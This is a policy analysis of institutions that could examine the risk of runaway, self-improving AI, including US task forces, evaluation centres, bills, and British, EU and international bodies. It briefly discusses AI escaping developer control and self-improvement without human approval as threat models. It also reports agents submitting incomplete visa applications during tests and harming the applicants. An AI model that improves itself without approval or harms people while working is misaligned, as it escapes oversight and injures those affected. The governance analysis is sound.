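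Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that spending is over a thousand times too low (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The pseudonymous post, written with the help of AI, puts 1 per cent of American GDP at about $290 billion a year. Britain's initial £100 million, about $125 million at the time, is less than a two-thousandth of that. But this compares one country's start-up grant for one institute with a budget for every kind of protection in an economy about eight times as large, and it leaves out everything that companies spend. The gap is probably very large on any fair accounting, but nobody can say whether it is tenfold or a thousandfold.

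A government can start closing the gap before it knows how large the gap is. It could immediately fund the experiments on compute and the first verification prototypes, then increase the budget each year as long as good proposals go unfunded. It could also require frontier developers to report their safety spending under common definitions and to list separately any work that mainly improves the product.

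## Who should carry out the examination, and what exists so far?

Money for research on runaway AI does little good unless somebody can run the experiments, read the companies' records and tell a minister what they mean. A body that did all of this would need five things:

- access to evidence inside the companies
- the technical skill to interpret that evidence and notice what is missing from it
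- independence from anyone who gains or loses by the findings
- enough authority that people with power listen
- continuity, so that it can compare this year's measurements with last year's

These needs conflict. Most people who understand automated AI research are employed by the companies that do it, and many own shares in them. Outsiders can get access by accepting limits on what they publish, as METR and Apollo Research did. Officials who report directly to a president will be heard, but the president can replace them or withhold their findings. Continuity has a drawback too, since an inspector who has worked beside the same engineers for ten years may be slow to accuse them.

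### The Super Intelligence Force

The US body with the most authority is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on 4 October 2026. A few days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the Force deals with AI in general, not just systems far beyond human ability.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice president and the defence secretary among the Force's members. The Force's recommendations are due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

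The Force began by putting pressure on companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests that summer. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help those affected repair their systems. A technical institute could not have given that order. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force is also considering mandatory incident reports.

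The Force is much weaker as an examiner. METR needed 11 weeks to study acceleration at a single company. According to Hindustan Times, the Force has about 17 weeks to cover finance, energy, transport, farming, water, biosecurity, civil liberties and the possible effects of too much regulation. None of the reported topics is specifically about AI that improves itself, though work on standards for advanced models could include it.

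Its independence is also doubtful. Clayton said the president wanted a group to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests come first, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist. A finding that the race itself is dangerous would embarrass both men's colleagues. The Force could still reach that finding, but outsiders would need to see its evidence to trust a conclusion either way.

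The Justice Department formed its own task force in October to coordinate prosecutions and deal with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review (2026), it concentrates on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and companies. That work is useful, but the task force's remit is poorly suited to an AI system that escapes its developer's control without anyone intending it.

### The accord and the evaluation centre

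In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. Engineers monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports.

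This is a sensible way to organise a company. It is also voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, and the companies will meet to write the standards themselves. Two companies could therefore comply by running tests of very different difficulty. The administration hasn't said how it will check compliance.

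The government's own evaluation centre, part of the Commerce Department, is the obvious candidate to carry out the examination. President Biden's administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, this autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a struggling office. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, that budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing.

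The centre has little continuity either. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute now runs the centre as well. By August the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Supporters hope this reporting arrangement will bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Both could happen, but outsiders can't tell how much the White House softens the findings while they stay secret.

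The rules for reviewing models are private too. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the government withheld its voluntary framework after meeting the largest companies in August, which annoyed smaller companies. There may be good reasons to hide the exact tests, but it is harder to justify hiding who gets tested and what happens when a model fails.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons expertise that no private company can match. This is a strong argument for government tests of whether a model could help build a weapon. But the centre would need economists and machine-learning researchers to study whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

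The Pentagon is a third body that could do this work. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told it to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which must forecast the path towards AGI, examine how people could keep control of it, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Its members can see intelligence on foreign projects that a university panel could not. But the armed forces also want to use the most capable AI they can get, and much of what the committee learns will probably stay classified.

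### What the new Congress could do

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If all the Democrats voted together, they would need four Republican senators to pass an AI bill, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump.

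Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants far stricter rules, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes. He doesn't expect enough votes to override a veto of strong rules unless another shocking incident occurs. Meanwhile, he suggests funding CAISSI through one of the bills that keep the government or armed forces running, because presidents find those hard to veto.

Members of both parties support more money for the centre. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Before the new Congress meets on 3 January, House Republicans hope to pass a wider AI bill that Obernolte co-wrote. That bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить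 слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). This is ten times the centre's present budget and slightly more than Britain spends. Writing the centre into law would also make it harder for a president to rename, redirect or close it.

Two other bills would require developers to give examiners access, but to different things. The American AI Security Act would make developers submit their models to the National Security Agency for a review of up to 60 days before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that reviewers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model that gave no such help could pass even if it were excellent at designing its successor. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so a shortage of reviewers could let models out without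 a completed review.

Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her bill comes closer than any other American bill to addressing the runaway scenario. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not accepted the changes, and without Republican votes the bill will fail in the Senate or be vetoed.

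Committees can hold hearings without anyone else's approval, and they can summon company staff and question them under oath. Wiblin would ask which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training and with how much compute, what evidence Anthropic has that further self-improvement is safe, and whether any company has left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. The answers could fill several gaps in the estimates of r.

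Members of Congress would need help to understand those answers. They once had an Office of Technology Assessment with its own scientists, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A select committee on AI could hire new experts and keep them. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, hasn't ruled one out, but some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because a select committee would take work from them. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen, though it has no power to demand documents.

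### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has much of what CAISSI lacks. It has money, has kept working since 2023 under governments of both main parties, and publishes research on loss of control. Its weakness is that companies choose whether to show it a model before release. Researchers who depend on companies' goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody asks them to. The institute is also part of the government department responsible for helping the AI industry grow.

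The British government describes possible emergencies in its public *National Risk Register*. The 2023 edition treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure like antimicrobial resistance, and gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as example harms. It had no separate entry for loss of control. This matters because officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each acute risk, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, and other departments plan for it.

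Nobody would have to settle the probability of a runaway before adding it. For accidents, the 2023 register placed the chance of the worst-case scenario over five years in one of five bands:

| Band | Chance over five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The illustrative range of 1 to 10 per cent by 2030 covers bands 3 and 4. Two officials whose estimates differ fivefold could easily put the scenario in neighbouring bands and still agree that somebody should plan for it. Given the experience with influenza, officials should write at least two worst cases, one sudden and one slow.

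The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of any of these bodies. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, test the models itself or through outside experts, and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A panel of independent scientists can also send it formal alerts about dangerous models. But its powers are weakest over systems that a company uses only internally, so it could learn a lot about a finished model and still miss the automated research that produced it. Another limit is that most of the laboratories are in America.

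### International panels and China

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's closest equivalent to the climate panel's assessments. The 2026 edition draws on 100 experts and runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the report's chair. The report covers topics ranging from deepfakes to biological weapons and makes no policy recommendations. Omitting them helps scientists from many countries sign a common text, but leaves ministers to work out what to do.

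Speed is the bigger problem. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and an update had to follow by October because AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". A yearly report can establish what scientists agree on before an intelligence explosion, but during one it would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

The United Nations General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and will summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policies. The panel gives countries without AI laboratories a voice, which they lack almost everywhere else. But it can't compel companies to hand over anything, and the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based, voted against appointing the panel's members.

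Concern about losing control of AI extends beyond the West. Version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement in Beijing that proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The framework doesn't show what officials do in private, and the scientists spoke only for themselves, but both documents give diplomats a starting point.

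The dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is the natural place to discuss runaway intelligence. The two sides could start by discussing what counts as human approval of an improvement made by an AI system. If an engineer gives a system a broad instruction and it then spends a week improving a training method on its own, it is unclear whether a person has approved the improvement or only the week of work. Officials can also use the dialogue to share findings and warnings, but American diplomats will have little to offer if their own evaluators have $10 million and cannot see what is happening inside the companies.

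### An agency, a panel or an audit

The existing bodies mostly follow one of three models, each with different strengths:

| Need | Standing public agency | Periodic expert panel | Company self-assessment with outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good if the law compels it | Mostly published evidence | Best, but on the company's terms |
| Skill | Depends on pay | High, but part-time | High |
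| Independence | Good from companies, weaker from ministers | Good if members have no stake | Weak if the company chooses and pays |
| Authority | Can advise officials or give orders | Persuasion only | Managers can act the same day |
| Continuity | Good if the agency exists in law | Long gaps between reports | Lasts while the company consents |

When companies choose their own auditors, they can shop for a lenient one, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20 per cent chance of clearing a system that ought to fail. A company that quietly consults five of them has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one who would clear it. Banks could choose among rating agencies in much the same way for their mortgage bonds before the financial crisis of 2007–08. The remedy is for a public body to assign the auditor and collect the fee from the company.

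A standing agency is best placed to examine a runaway, because somebody has to take the same measurements month after month and respond within days if they change. The failures of CAISSI suggest some rules for such an agency. Its director should serve a fixed term of about five years and be removable only for misconduct. The law should set its publication dates, so that a missed report is a warning. The agency should report to the legislature as well as to ministers, and belong to a department that doesn't promote the AI industry.

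An agency can make mistakes, though, and its staff may be reluctant to admit them. An expert panel with access to the unredacted evidence could review the agency's methods once a year and publish any disagreements. The companies' internal teams would still be the fastest source of information, but would no longer have the final say in assessing it.

### Company scientists and conflicts of interest

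An agency that refused to hire anyone from a frontier developer would be independent but would lack the knowledge it needs. If it hired freely from these developers, its staff would soon be judging their friends, sometimes while holding shares in the friends' employer. A reasonable compromise is to hire former staff, require them to sell their shares, and keep them off investigations of their old company for a year or two. This will exclude some good candidates, particularly if the agency can't offer even a fraction of what they would give up.

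The same difficulty affects published warnings, such as the paper by Chan and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI or Anthropic. Horvitz's employer, Microsoft, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real. A company scientist would sign a warning about it 60 per cent of the time if it is real, and still 40 per cent of the time if it isn't, because the warning makes his employer look important. His signature should raise the reader's estimate to only about 14 per cent (0.06/0.42). A scientist with nothing to gain might also sign 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real, but just 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Her signature would raise the estimate to 40 per cent (0.06/0.15). Ten signatures from one company add much less than ten from people with different interests, because the company's scientists may all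 share the same motive.

A warning is more persuasive when the speaker gives something up to make it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though sincere people are often wrong. Wiblin counts the resignation and the break-in at Hugging Face among the events that did most to persuade Congress to act.

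Examiners can have interests other than money. Evaluators want companies to invite them back, and a professor who has called the danger absurd for years has a reputation to protect. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which avoids recommendations, but he also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, which urges governments to prepare. In his interview with Transformer, he made clear when he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair. Readers may still wonder whether someone with his views can summarise the evidence neutrally, so it would help if such a report had two chairs who disagree about the danger.

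Examiners should declare their shareholdings, employers and funders before they start.

### Asking the public

Clayton's Force has promised to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. An open invitation like this tends to attract people who already have strong opinions or paid lobbyists. The companies can send lawyers to every meeting, while a nurse whose hospital depends on an AI system may never hear about the consultation.

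Polls reach a broader group. Wiblin cites surveys in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67 per cent thought AI was advancing too fast, against 2 per cent who thought it too slow. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues mention, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. These figures make it hard to claim that the public wants no oversight. But the pollsters didn't ask how many years people would wait for a new cancer drug to make a loss of control less likely.

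Experts have no special standing on that question, and the Brookhaven physicists did not claim any when they reviewed the collider. The public can't estimate how much progress more research effort would bring, and shouldn't have to, but people can judge how much danger they would accept, who should bear the burden of delay and whom they would trust with the power to stop a company.

Ireland's citizens' assembly is a good model for such questions. In 2016 Ireland recruited 99 citizens at random to consider abortion law and other subjects. They heard from experts and campaigners over several weekends before voting, and a referendum followed in 2018. An assembly on runaway AI could hear from both Narayanan and Christiano, then choose between specific options, such as a six-month pause that halves a 4 per cent risk. With about 100 members, chance alone could make a vote differ from the population's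 view by around ten percentage points, so the members' reasons would matter more than the exact count. Ministers should have to answer each recommendation in writing within a few months, including the ones they reject.
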